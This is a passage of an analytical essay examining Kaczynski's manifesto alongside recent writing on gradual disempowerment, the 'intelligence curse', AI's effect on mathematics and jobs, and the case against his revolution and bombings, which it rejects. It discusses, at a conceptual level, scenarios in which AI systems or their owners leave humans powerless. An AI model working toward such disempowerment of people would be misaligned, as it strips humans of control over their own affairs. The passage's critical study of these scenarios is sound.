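*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economics of *Gradual Disempowerment*. It argues that people would still own the companies, so the income that no longer went to workers would go to human shareholders. If AI systems somehow earned money for themselves, governments could tax it. Power might end up with a few rich people and officials, but they would have strong reasons to keep it and few others to coordinate with. Everyone could still lose control even if AIs pursued the goals their owners wanted, but the essay's author guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AIs with other goals.

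This good objection also applies to §173. One possible reply is that people can own something on paper without controlling it. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he does not decide how to spend them. However, English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so their history is a poor example of quiet drift. A stronger version of the reply is about skill. Shareholders who can't understand what their company does may own it for decades without being able to direct it, unless they have AI advisers they can trust.

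*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI that really had their interests at heart might govern better. Evidence about results cannot settle this disagreement with Kaczynski, because even very good government by machines would not meet his definition of freedom. Kulveit and colleagues take a position in between. They care whether people's lives go well, but would count it as an enormous loss if humanity could no longer direct its own resources, even if nobody's quality of life fell.

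People might also notice the drift and resist it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios such as *Gradual Disempowerment* show a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it, such as a sharp change in public attitudes. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and explain how companies with growing profits could weaken it. But the objection applies well to §173, where Kaczynski describes people delegating one decision after another without ever changing their minds.

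*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a slow process also gives people time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with AI's help. In the grid example, one bad winter blackout might make voters demand manual controls and regular drills. They would need to do so before the last engineers who could run the grid by hand had retired.

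## Superfluous people: life under those who control the machines

If people keep control of the machines, Kaczynski writes in §174, the average man may still control his car and his computer, but a tiny elite will control the large systems. He thinks this is already true, but he expects the elite to gain better techniques for controlling everyone else. It will also no longer need their work, so most people will be "superfluous, a useless burden on the system".

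### What the elite might do

Kaczynski thinks what happens next depends on the elite's character. A ruthless elite might simply kill most of humanity. A humane one might use propaganda, or psychological or biological techniques, to lower the birth rate until only the elite remained. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might decide to look after everyone, meeting their physical needs, finding each person a wholesome hobby and sending anyone dissatisfied for "treatment". He thinks life would then be so purposeless that the elite would have to re-engineer people, either to remove their need for the power process or to redirect it into the hobby. He grants that they might be happy, but says they would have the status of "domestic animals".

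If women had one child each on average, the managed decline in births would take ten generations, or roughly 300 years, to reduce 8 billion people to 8 million, because each generation would be about half the size of the one before. By Kaczynski's own argument about dictators and their successors, no elite could keep up such a program for that long, and an elite of good shepherds could not count on kind successors. Birth rates have also fallen below replacement in most rich countries without anyone planning it, so a shrinking population would be poor evidence that an elite was carrying out this plan.

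### If computer scientists fail

Kaczynski also considers a future without true AI (§175). Machines still take over the simpler tasks, so a growing number of less able people cannot find work. Those who keep their jobs need ever more training and must be ever more reliable and docile, "more and more like cells of a giant organism". Such a society might encourage competition for prestige and power, but only a few people could reach the top.

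He then describes a mixture of these futures, in which machines do the important work and people keep busy with services such as shining one another's shoes, driving one another around in taxis, making handicrafts and waiting on tables (§176). Kaczynski calls this "thoroughly contemptible" and expects many people to turn to drugs, crime, cults or hate groups. His examples make his case look stronger than it is, because nurses and teachers also provide services, and few of them would call their work pointless.

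The world of 2026 doesn't quite fit either of his main cases. AI proves theorems and writes software, which is more than §175 allows, but it cannot yet do everything better than people, as the machines in §172 can. Kaczynski was also wrong, or at least early, in expecting machines to displace people "at the lower levels of ability" first. AI has become very good at programming and mathematics, while most cleaning and plumbing still requires a person.

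In §177, Kaczynski forecasts what life will be like 40 to 100 years after 1995, between 2035 and 2095. He considers it overwhelmingly probable that, if the system survives, people will by then be more dependent than ever on large organizations and more thoroughly socialized. Their physical and mental qualities will be engineered to a considerable degree, and only supervised remnants of wild nature will be left. He thinks genetic engineering will probably have transformed human beings and other important organisms completely within a few centuries.

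It is too early to judge this forecast. People have clearly become more dependent on a handful of technology companies since 1995. Engineering of human qualities has hardly begun, though Kaczynski would probably count psychiatric drugs as an example.

### Why kindness might not last

In §174, whether most people survive depends on whether the elite happens to be kind. In his 2016 book, Kaczynski argues that competition would decide this instead, because states and companies look after people only as long as it is to their advantage. Once machines outperformed people, natural selection would favor the organizations that got rid of the people, possibly in stages to reduce the risk of rebellion. The machines would only have to be better at the technical decisions that help an organization survive and spread. They would not need to write novels or hold a conversation, since social skills such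 as tact would be of no use once humans were gone. As evidence that the process had already begun, he pointed to cuts in pensions and benefits in the United States and Europe.

Kaczynski applies the same reasoning to technologists who hope that machines will make them immortal. He argues that an organization would have no more reason to preserve an obsolete engineer than an obsolete cleaner. Some hope to stay useful by merging with machines, but he replies that their biological parts would last only until artificial ones could do the same job more cheaply.

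This argument depends on how much it costs to keep people alive. Suppose two rival powers start out equal and run almost entirely on machines. The first spends nothing on people and grows by 10 percent a year, while the second supports its population and grows more slowly. If that support lowers the second power's growth by three percentage points, the first will be about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. But if machines have made both so rich that supporting everyone lowers growth by only 0.2 points, the first will be just 1.2 times as large after a century, which may not be enough to conquer the second.

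People would therefore be in the most danger early on, while supporting them was still expensive. Their safety after that would also depend on the cost staying low, which it might not if people occupied land or used energy that the machines needed.

### The value of human work

Kaczynski assumes that people will lose their economic value, that they will lose their political power as a result, and that a comfortable life without necessary work is empty. He does not separate these claims, but each could be true without the others. Many retired people, for example, do no paid work but still vote and enjoy their lives.

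The usual objection to the claim about economic value is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from dividing work even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. Every meal the person cooks saves the machine three minutes, enough to write five reports, so it makes sense to leave some cooking to the person.

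Comparative advantage ensures that people still have something useful to do, but it doesn't ensure that they can live on the wage. A machine might do in three minutes what takes a person an hour. If machine time costs $400 an hour, those three minutes are worth $20, and an employer might pay nearly that much for the person's hour. If machine time costs $2 an hour, they are worth ten cents. People's wages therefore depend on machines remaining scarce.

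American horses also had a comparative advantage in some work, but their owners cut the number of horses and mules from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960 because tractors and trucks did most of the work for less than the price of feed.

A better objection is that customers may sometimes prefer a human nurse, priest or musician even if a machine is cheaper and technically better. That demand could support many jobs, as long as ordinary people have money to spend. If the owners of the machines receive nearly all the income, the remaining human jobs will mostly involve serving those owners, which is close to what Kaczynski found contemptible in §176.

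Evidence from the 2026 labor market is mixed and mostly concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in a Stanford paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*, reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else was probably holding employers back.

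The French result is roughly what one would expect first if AI were replacing people, since it is easier for a company to stop recruiting than to dismiss staff. One would also expect it if employers were merely being cautious about a new technology. Even with the gap found in the Stanford study, young people in those occupations are far from superfluous, because most still have jobs. None of the three studies can show what will happen to wages if AI becomes able to do whole jobs cheaply.

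### Votes without bargaining power

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that political power would follow economic value. Their model is the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with bad governments and poor citizens. A state funded by oil needs its citizens less, as *Gradual Disempowerment* also points out. Drago and Laine argue that AI could put every government and large company in this position. They expect employers to stop hiring junior staff first and then replace increasingly senior people, which they call "pyramid replacement".

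Drago and Laine's argument is closer to Kaczynski's 2016 book than to §174, because it depends on what powerful people gain by investing in others, not on how kind they are. It requires only that the powerful neglect the masses, not that anyone want them dead. Unlike Kaczynski, Drago and Laine want to keep the technology and change the incentives. They propose preventing AI catastrophes without concentrating control, spreading AI tools that make individuals more productive, and strengthening democratic institutions. Kaczynski's point about hybrids applies to these tools, which protect people's bargaining power only as long as a person with a machine does better than the machine alone.

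The pessimists have some historical support. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argued that nineteenth-century elites gave people the vote largely because they feared revolution. If so, an elite with automated police and no need of workers would have less reason to keep sharing power. But elites had other motives too. British Conservatives gave the vote to many urban workingmen in 1867 partly to outmaneuver the Liberals. Kaczynski treats the elite as a single person deciding what to do with everyone else, but real elites quarrel, and a losing faction has a motive to seek allies among the public.

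Ownership might protect people better than work does. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969. It put much of the oil revenue into a public fund that by 2025 was worth nearly $2 trillion, or about $350,000 for each Norwegian. Oil did not make Norway's voters powerless, but the comparison with an automated economy is imperfect because Norway still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes.

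Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money, and his successor won the 2018 election after promising larger payments. A state can easily cut an income it pays to residents, but as long as elections still work, they can vote for candidates who promise to restore it.

People without economic value would not necessarily lose political power. More plausibly, they would lose one means of defending it and have to rely more on laws, votes and property. Citizens who want a share in the machines, or limits on automated policing, are therefore better placed to demand them while employers and governments still need their work. Kaczynski would answer that laws eventually lapse, but a right to income that nearly every voter wants to keep is harder to repeal than most rights.

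### Bostrom's solved world

Kaczynski would still call life empty if everyone had an income and a vote and nobody had to work. In §34 he says that history's leisured aristocrats usually became bored, hedonistic and demoralized. He gives no names, and exceptions are easy to think of. Charles Darwin, for example, lived on family money and spent eight years studying barnacles. But Darwin could find out things that nobody else knew, and even that kind of purpose might disappear in a world where machines are better at finding things out.

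The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines this problem at length in *Deep Utopia* (2024). *The Unabomber's Ethics* names him as a prominent defender of human enhancement who has come to share some of Kaczynski's worries about technology. Bostrom imagines a "solved world" with advanced technology and good government. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs people's paid work, from deep redundancy, in which much of what they do in their free time has lost its practical point as well. For example, people don't need to exercise if a drug keeps them just as fit, and parents may wonder what purpose they serve if a robot looks after their child better.

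In some respects Bostrom's world is worse than Kaczynski's, since even the wholesome hobby may seem pointless. But Bostrom thinks life there could still be very good. People could feel intense pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could adopt artificial purposes, as players of a game do when they accept rules that make it harder to win. They would also still have some purposes because of what other people want from them. If a grandmother wants her grandson to write to her himself, a machine cannot do it for him.

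Artificial purposes are roughly what Kaczynski called surrogate activities, so he and Bostrom disagree more about the worth of these activities than about how such people would spend their days. Rohingya refugees benefited from a job that researchers gave them, which offers Bostrom some support, but they may have believed that the work was useful to someone. Nobody knows whether people would stay content for a lifetime with goals they knew were unnecessary.

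In comparing people to domestic animals, Kaczynski complains both that their hobbies are trivial and that someone else has engineered people to be satisfied with those hobbies.

The complaint about engineering people is the stronger one. Someone whose keepers have altered them to enjoy chess lives much like a domestic animal, but a person who chooses to spend the day playing chess, owns a share of the machines and votes on how they are run does not. Kaczynski would reply that both depend on a system they cannot control, and by his definition of freedom he would be right.

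### Mathematicians and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2026 mathematicians began to experience machines taking over work that people love. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, recalls telling audiences as recently as January that AI had not substantially affected the subject. In August, Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, still argued that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians.

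Then, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of a function, which are closely tied to how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

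In the same week, one of Kaczynski's letters spread online because he had predicted in it that AI would end human-centered mathematics (Sagar 2026, *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism*). Sagar neither quotes nor dates the letter, so it is unclear how soon Kaczynski expected this or why. The prediction fits §172, where he supposes that machines can do everything better than people.

Kaczynski may not have regretted the prospect of AI ending mathematics as a human pursuit, since by his standards it was a surrogate activity. He had been a mathematician himself, and in another letter, to a correspondent called M.K., he says he found mathematics fun but "boring and empty" in a deeper sense. He had kept to pure mathematics because applied work would have helped the technological society he hated. But he thought pure mathematics was "only a game", and he could not understand why people spent their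 lives on it.

Some mathematicians would agree that their work is a game, but not that it deserves contempt. According to an essay in Boston Review, Pierre Deligne, one of the most honored mathematicians alive, chose the career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". The essay describes mathematical research as one of the last examples of unalienated labor, work that people do freely and for its own sake, and raises the question of how much longer it can survive.

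Mathematicians' grief suggests that mathematics mattered a great deal to them. After OpenAI published a large batch of results in October, Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal (the best-known prize in mathematics) in 2022, said he had cried and that the company had "annihilated my field of research". Steven Strogatz of Cornell described enormous grief, but also said that some days he was exhilarated. Thompson (2026) quotes both in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*. A professor can lose a field of research while keeping a salary and a vote, so this loss of purpose is largely separate from the economic and political losses in §174. The grief is also awkward for Kaczynski's view that surrogate activities left people unfulfilled, since people do not usually weep over something that never satisfied them.

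Others have directed their anger at the companies. In June, 16 researchers published the Leiden Declaration, which called for rules on transparency, attribution and peer review (Fortune, 2026). Terence Tao, perhaps the most famous living mathematician, spoke in a congress lecture of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices", according to Scientific American. In September, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists issued a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), on how far the goals of AI companies diverge from those of mathematicians. Days later, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the larger danger of existential risk from AI. Their letter, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026), explains that mathematicians can see how fast AI is developing without relying on what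 the companies say.

Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) argues that good conjectures are scarce and that mathematicians have found new ones by struggling with old ones. This struggle taught them which techniques were promising and which questions were worth asking next. If AI settles conjectures in large numbers, people may stop developing that judgment, and mathematics could run short of good conjectures. AI might learn to propose them too, but that would be little comfort to people who wanted to do that work themselves.

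The optimists think mathematics was never only about proving theorems. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, complains that the profession is obsessed with who proves a theorem first, although much of the hard work lies in making sense of results. The Riemann proof left much of that work undone. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to write a readable version and called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". Within two weeks others had cut the Lean version to 300,000 lines, then to 76,000, and Defector notes that Fields medalists were starting to understand it.

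Chess gives some reason to think that people can still enjoy an activity after machines surpass them at it. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and people still play, study and watch the game. But a chess player wants to beat an opponent, while many mathematicians want to discover something nobody knows, which they can't do if a machine discovers it first. They can still enjoy understanding the result, as students enjoy understanding theorems proved centuries ago.

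Avigad goes further and expects mathematics to thrive. He argues that people will need it to use AI safely and to keep control of their own decisions. If he is right, mathematicians will be needed as well as contented, because someone has to judge whether a machine has answered the right question. But learning to judge this takes years of training, and he reports that students and early-career researchers are especially uncertain what to do.

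## From the diagnosis to revolution and violence

After describing several possible futures, Kaczynski concludes that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences" (§179). A reader could agree that technology threatens freedom, and even that AI may leave people with nothing important to do, and still not accept this. To get from the threat to the destruction of industrial society, Kaczynski needs five more premises:

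1. No reform can preserve freedom within industrial society.
2. Every likely future in which the system survives is intolerable (§§177–179).
3. The system may well collapse anyway, and an early collapse would do less harm than a late one (§§3, 167).
4. Freedom and dignity matter more than a long life (§168).
5. A revolution is easier than reform (§§140–142).

Kaczynski's arguments for the first premise show that reform is difficult, but not that it is impossible. That might be enough to justify a revolution that did little harm. But the more people a revolution would kill, the more certain he needs to be that nothing milder could work.

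### The futures he leaves out

Kaczynski admits in §177 that his scenarios don't cover every possibility, but says he can think of no plausible one that is "any more palatable". In *The Unabomber’s Ethics*, Moen objects that Kaczynski considers only two outcomes, the eradication of humanity and a society like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the state conditions and drugs people into contentment. Moen says Kaczynski gives no argument for this. That is slightly unfair, since §§175 and 176 describe futures in which people still work, and Kaczynski's theory of competition is a reason to expect bad outcomes. But he never shows that a good outcome is impossible, and he concedes in §2 that the system may eventually achieve a low level of physical and psychological suffering. He finds such a future intolerable because people would lose freedom as he defines it, so those who define freedom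 differently have less reason to reject it.

Moen contrasts Kaczynski with Bostrom and with Julian Savulescu, another philosopher who defends human enhancement. Both fear some of the same dangers as Kaczynski but think technology could also give people longer, richer and safer lives. They recommend research on threats to humanity's survival, stronger institutions and more international cooperation. Savulescu also favors more surveillance and "moral enhancement", the use of social or biological techniques to make people more cooperative and empathetic. Kaczynski would have taken the proposal for moral enhancement as proof that he was right, because he predicted that society would engineer people to suit their technology. That objection doesn't apply to the other recommendations, which don't require altering human nature.

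Moen also thinks that Kaczynski's confident forecasts clash with his claim that no society can predict its own development. Even if Kaczynski can justifiably predict that industrial society will fail, he could still not know what would come next. In §165 he accepts that nobody can predict what would emerge from a collapse, yet in §184 he is certain that most people would live close to nature. He also expects local communities to gain autonomy because distant governments could no longer control them.

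History gives only limited support to Kaczynski's view that destroying industry would make people free. He says the survivors would have to be peasants, herdsmen, fishermen or hunters. Most would be peasants, because by most estimates hunting and gathering never fed more than about ten million people worldwide. Landlords in pre-industrial societies controlled peasants without modern technology. Peasants often owed them labor or a large share of the harvest, and Russian serfs could not leave their villages without permission. Those serfs were unfree by Kaczynski's own definition, so a revolution could destroy industry and still fail to make people free.

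### Collapse now or later

Kaczynski says in §167 that revolutionaries could bring down the system only if it was already in enough trouble to have a good chance of breaking down by itself. He argues that they might reduce the disaster by hastening the fall, since a larger system would do more damage when it fell.

Whether revolutionaries would reduce the number of deaths by causing a collapse now depends on how likely a later collapse is. The United Nations projects that the world's population will rise from about 8.3 billion today to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If a collapse killed the same share of people at either date, the later one would kill about 24 percent more people. But the later collapse might never happen, whereas one that revolutionaries caused now would be certain. Causing it now would lower the expected number of deaths only if the chance of the later collapse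 was above about 80 percent (8.3 divided by 10.3), which is much higher than "a good chance" suggests.

Kaczynski could reply that the share of deaths would rise as people forgot how to live without machines. If half of humanity would die now and everyone would die later, the threshold drops to 40 percent, and it drops further if we also count the people who would never be born. In his 2016 book he expects near-extinction, which would fit this reply, but an admittedly unproved opinion seems a weak basis for causing billions of deaths.

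Kaczynski was right that delaying the revolution puts more people at risk, because the world's population has grown from about 5.7 billion when he published the manifesto in 1995. But roughly four billion people have been born since, and most of them would never have lived if it had succeeded then.

The second and third premises also concern different futures. If the system would otherwise survive, bringing it down early does not prevent a later collapse. If it would fall anyway, people may never live under the elite described in §174. Kaczynski can combine the premises by arguing that the system will either survive, which is intolerable, or fall, which is worse the longer it takes. This argument works only if he has ruled out the possibility that the system survives in a tolerable form.

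### What eight billion people depend on

Kaczynski says that many people would die in a sudden breakdown, because the world's population "cannot even feed itself any longer without advanced technology" (§167). He does not estimate how many.

Fertilizer gives some idea of how many people depend on industry. Crops need nitrogen, and factories supply much of it by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually made from natural gas. *How a Century of Ammonia Synthesis Changed the World* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimated that this fertilizer fed 48 percent of the world's people. Vaclav Smil's *Enriching the Earth* (2001) put the figure at about 40 percent. Those shares of today's population would be between 3.3 and 4 billion people.

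Not all of them would necessarily starve without it, since people could eat some of the grain they now feed to animals, and farmers could plant more beans and clover, which add nitrogen to the soil. But these figures cover only fertilizer. Without industry, people would also lose tractors, electric pumps, and the ships and trucks that carry food, and more than half of all people live in towns and cities that grow little of their own. In 1800, before farming was industrialized, the world had about one billion people. With better seeds and better knowledge of soil, pre-industrial methods might support more than that today, but probably far fewer than eight billion.

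The loss of modern medicine would kill many of the people who had enough to eat. *Global Incidence, Prevalence, and Mortality of Type 1 Diabetes in 2021* (Gregory et al., 2022) estimated that 8.4 million people had type 1 diabetes. Without insulin, most of them would die within weeks or months. About 32 million people were taking drugs for HIV in 2024, according to the United Nations' AIDS program. Children would suffer most. *Infant and Child Death in the Human Environment of Evolutionary Adaptation* (Volk and Atkinson, 2013) found that in hunter-gatherer and historical populations, about 27 percent of infants died in their first year and nearly half of all children died before puberty. Today fewer than 4 percent of children die before the age of five.

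Kaczynski hopes that a slower breakdown might reduce the population more through fewer births than through more deaths. Even at one child per woman, the population would take about 90 years to fall to one billion. But he calls it naive to think that people could phase out technology smoothly, and the factories that make contraceptives would have to close too.

Some of the first people to make this objection shared Kaczynski's hatred of industry. David Watson, writing as T. Fulano, published *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society* (1996) in *Fifth Estate*, a Detroit anarchist paper that had long opposed industrial technology. He pointed out that people already depend on machines, so Kaczynski recommends the same "suicide" he warns about in §173. Watson compared Kaczynski's attitude to that of an International Monetary Fund consultant who would let some of a population starve for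 the sake of the economy in the long run.

Kaczynski's answer to the harm a revolution would cause is that "you can't eat your cake and have it too" (§185). He also argues that industrial society itself causes immense suffering, and that nobody knows what climate change or genetic engineering in the hands of dictators will do (§169). He can fairly count those harms, but if nobody knows how bad they will be, they are a poor reason to choose a revolution that he himself thinks will probably kill people.

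### Freedom against life

"To many of us," Kaczynski writes in §168, "freedom and dignity are more important than a long life". We usually admire people who risk death for freedom, but they are deciding mainly about their own lives. Kaczynski's revolutionaries, whom he expected to be a minority, would decide for everyone, including diabetics and newborn children. By his own account, nobody is free while someone else has power over them, and few powers are greater than deciding whether strangers will have food.

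A defender could reply that industry was also forced on people who never chose it. This is true, and for many indigenous peoples it was fatal. That is a good argument for leaving such people alone and protecting their land, but it doesn't justify forcing the opposite choice on billions of others.

Kaczynski tried to live apart from industrial society but felt that it would not let him. In *Ted Kaczynski Letter to M. K*, he quotes his journal on a trip to a favorite plateau, where he found new roads in every direction. The sight broke his heart, and he wrote that only the collapse of technological society could save the place. His grief sounds real, but The Technium, a blog by Kevin Kelly, dates the discovery to around 1983, five years after the first bomb, so it can't explain why he started bombing. Kelly also notes that Kaczynski restocked his supplies in town.

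Moen explains why Kaczynski would accept so much death for so uncertain a result by comparing the revolution to an escape from a concentration camp. A prisoner may sensibly try to escape even if the attempt will probably fail, because everything good is outside. If Kaczynski saw industrial society that way, he didn't need to believe the revolution would succeed. But unlike prisoners in a camp, most people in industrial society show no sign of wanting to leave it for good. Many people who knew both ways of life have moved in the opposite direction, like the Mbuti women who married into farming villages.

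### A revolution that would have to last

Kaczynski argues that revolution can be easier than reform because it inspires more devotion (§§141–142). He thinks few people will give their lives to restricting genetic engineering, but many may sacrifice themselves for a whole new world. His examples are the French and Russian revolutions. He admits that both failed to create the societies their leaders wanted, but they succeeded in destroying the old ones, and his only goal is to destroy the existing society (§182).

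Those revolutionaries promised hungry people bread and land, but Kaczynski's would take food away from most people. He recognizes the problem. If a green party won control of Congress and shrank the economy, he says, voters would blame it for the shortages and vote it out (§194). He therefore counts on a crisis so severe that people blame the industrial system instead. Watson predicted in Fifth Estate that a campaign to cause collapse would instead frighten people into turning to the state for protection. Americans' response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, when Congress quickly expanded the government's surveillance powers, suggests that Watson was closer to the truth. Watson also thought that only majorities could bring about the necessary change, though he agreed that determined minorities could help.

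The strategic chapters of *Anti-Tech Revolution* call for a small, disciplined movement whose only aim is to end the technological system. The movement would seize its chance during a severe crisis. According to Moen, Kaczynski wanted its members to have no scruples and to fear nothing, not even nuclear war.

Such a revolution would also have to succeed almost everywhere at once. Moen points out that countries that kept advanced technology would gain an advantage over those that gave it up, as Kaczynski's own theory of competition implies. Kaczynski accepts the risk that dictators might end up controlling the system, because he thinks the difference between a democratic industrial society and a dictatorial one is very small compared with the difference between either and a society without industry (§195). He suggests that dictators might even be preferable, since their systems tend to be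 inefficient and so more likely to break down. China, one of the dictatorships he names, has since become the world's largest manufacturer. For anyone who does see a large difference between democracy and dictatorship, a partly successful revolution could be the worst outcome, because it could reduce freedom without reducing technology.

Then someone would have to stop people from rebuilding. Kaczynski has a good argument that this would be easier than it sounds (§§207–212). He distinguishes small-scale technology, which a village can maintain on its own, from technology that depends on large organizations. Roman water wheels outlived the empire, but its aqueducts did not. Refrigerators also depend on large organizations. A few local craftsmen could hardly make the parts, and even if they did, they would need a generator, along with copper wire to build it and machinery to make the wire.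 Kaczynski thinks that once such technology had been lost for a generation, people would take centuries to recover it. He doubts that they would want to, since of the four most advanced civilizations of the late Middle Ages, only Europe went on to develop rapidly.

But survivors of a modern collapse, unlike medieval Indians and Chinese, would remember refrigerators, antibiotics and electric light, and they would have scrap metal and books. Moen says that to prevent a recovery, the revolutionaries would presumably have to burn every advanced library, destroy every computer that held scientific articles, and imprison, brainwash or execute everyone with an advanced scientific education.

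One of Kaczynski's own arguments also counts against any lasting ban. He warns revolutionaries not to pursue social justice, because enforcing it would require central organization, fast transport and communications, and so most of modern technology (§201). A worldwide ban on factories would need enforcement too, because without it the first region to make good steel again would have better weapons than its neighbors. Kaczynski says there is no use worrying about what people will do in 500 or 1,000 years (§212). So even if everything went as he hoped, billions of people might die to postpone the problem for a few centuries.

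### Killing for an audience

Kaczynski's claim that he had to kill to gain readers (§96) is separate from his argument for revolution, so someone could want the revolution and still reject the bombings. He reasons that publishers would probably have refused the essay, that few people would have read it if it had been published, and that most of those readers would soon have forgotten it because the mass media exposed them to so much other material.

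He was right that violence would bring him readers. The issue of the *Post* that carried the manifesto sold about 1.2 million copies, according to *A Revolutionary for Our Times* (Skrbina, 2010). But other critics of technology had found publishers without violence. Ellul and Mumford were already in print, and in 1995 Kirkpatrick Sale published a sympathetic history of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Fifth Estate found nothing like the manifesto in its files of rejected manuscripts, although Watson said the paper would have turned it down as too long, too badly written and too confused. Watson thought the argument of §96 defeated itself, because if the media make people forget whatever they read, they will remember the murders but not the essay. The paragraph sounded to him like a late rationalization of "wayward grudge killings".

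Kaczynski sent his first bomb in 1978 and first killed someone in December 1985, but he did not demand publication of his manifesto until 1995. Besides publication, his stated purposes included destabilizing the system and encouraging others who wanted to destroy it, according to letters summarized by NCJRS (1996), a US government library of criminal justice documents.

Even if Kaczynski had no other way to find readers, that would not justify killing. Many people believe they know something urgent that nobody will print, and the same reasoning would justify killing by all of them. The bombings are also hard to reconcile with his own moral rules. His *Morality and Revolution* lists six principles. The first forbids harming anyone who has not harmed or threatened you, and the second allows self-defense and retaliation. Hugh Scrutton, whom he killed, owned a computer store. Killing him broke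 the first rule unless selling computers counts as a threat. If it does, it is hard to see why selling supplies to Kaczynski, or his buying them, would not count too, since these are also part of the industrial economy.

Some radical critics were ambivalent about Kaczynski's violence. Watson called most of the victims little more than bystanders, but described the last two men Kaczynski killed as functionaries who profited from the destruction of nature. He concluded that "we need neither condemn nor condone" the bomber. John Zerzan thought mail bombs "too random" and their harm to bystanders unjustifiable, yet praised Kaczynski's courage and honor. Watson also compared Kaczynski with General Colin Powell, whom Americans honored after a war in Iraq that killed vastly more people. Skrbina (2015), in *On the Question of Technological Slavery*, similarly begins with American military action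 in Afghanistan as a "study in comparative morality". These comparisons may embarrass people who condemn Kaczynski's killings but accept those in war, yet they do not excuse his bombings.

### Skrbina's attempt to separate the two

David Skrbina taught philosophy at the University of Michigan-Dearborn from 2003 to 2018, according to *Anti-Technology and the Unabomber with David Skrbina* (2022). He exchanged letters with Kaczynski for years and wrote the introduction to *Technological Slavery*. In the introduction, he calls Kaczynski's tactics "deplorable" but asks readers to separate the crimes from the ideas, which he argues are no weaker because their author is in prison. He is surely right up to a point, because whether cars have made walking harder doesn't depend on who says so.

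Skrbina restates Kaczynski's argument in five steps: people evolved with simple technology; modern society puts them and nature under unprecedented stress; the stress will grow until the system controls them completely; no reform can prevent this; and people must therefore bring the system to an end. He writes that "the logic is sound" and invites readers to challenge the premises.

Skrbina supports the second step with a thought experiment. He compares the two million years of human existence to the life of a 50-year-old man, in which the 10,000 years since farming began would be the last three months. He then imagines taking a hunter-gatherer of that age through a farm, a village and a city in three months, and leaving him in a suburb in a suit and tie. The man would struggle, but nobody has to make that journey in one lifetime. A hunter-gatherer's baby who grew up in a suburb would find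 it as ordinary as the neighbors' children do. Skrbina replies that our bodies and minds are still those of hunter-gatherers. That may well explain obesity and some kinds of stress, but it doesn't show that people cannot live well in modern society.

Skrbina's logic is also unsound, because an incurable disease does not by itself justify an operation that the patient probably won't survive. His last step requires the premise that ending the system would be better than living with it. He mentions several possible objections, including that reform may be possible and that revolution may be futile, but not that a revolution could kill billions of people.

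This limits how far anyone can separate Kaczynski's ideas from violence. People can accept his diagnosis without accepting his bombings, as Watson largely did. They can even support a revolution without bombings, since Kaczynski says that it may or may not involve physical violence (§§4, 193), though he adds in *In Defense of Violence* that accepting nonviolence as a principle would in effect mean giving up on revolution. But a sudden end to industry would kill far more people than he did, even if the revolutionaries used no physical violence. A supporter who deplores his three murders still has to explain why the deaths caused by ending industry would be acceptable.

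Skrbina proposes a slow and peaceful retreat from technology, with time for the population to shrink and for farmers to relearn old methods. That would avoid most of the deaths, but it would require governments worldwide to follow a common plan for generations. If they could do that, they could presumably also control the most dangerous technologies and keep the rest, and the fourth step of his argument would be false.

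## Writers on AI who quote him, and what they accept

Several well-known writers on technology have done roughly what Skrbina asks, using some of Kaczynski's arguments while condemning his bombings. They disagree about which arguments are worth keeping, and none of them calls for his revolution.

### Kurzweil prints the passage

The passage on intelligent machines (§§172–174) owes much of its fame to Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who expects humans to merge with computers. He printed it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge" and named Kaczynski only at the end.

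Kurzweil then discusses the passage with an imagined reader and admits he was surprised by how much of the manifesto he agreed with. He accepts the argument of §121 that people cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. He also thinks that people in 1999 already depended on computers as heavily as §173 describes, although the machines were not yet intelligent enough to be in control. He disagrees with Kaczynski that the harms outweigh the benefits, but concedes that his own view is a belief he can't easily demonstrate.

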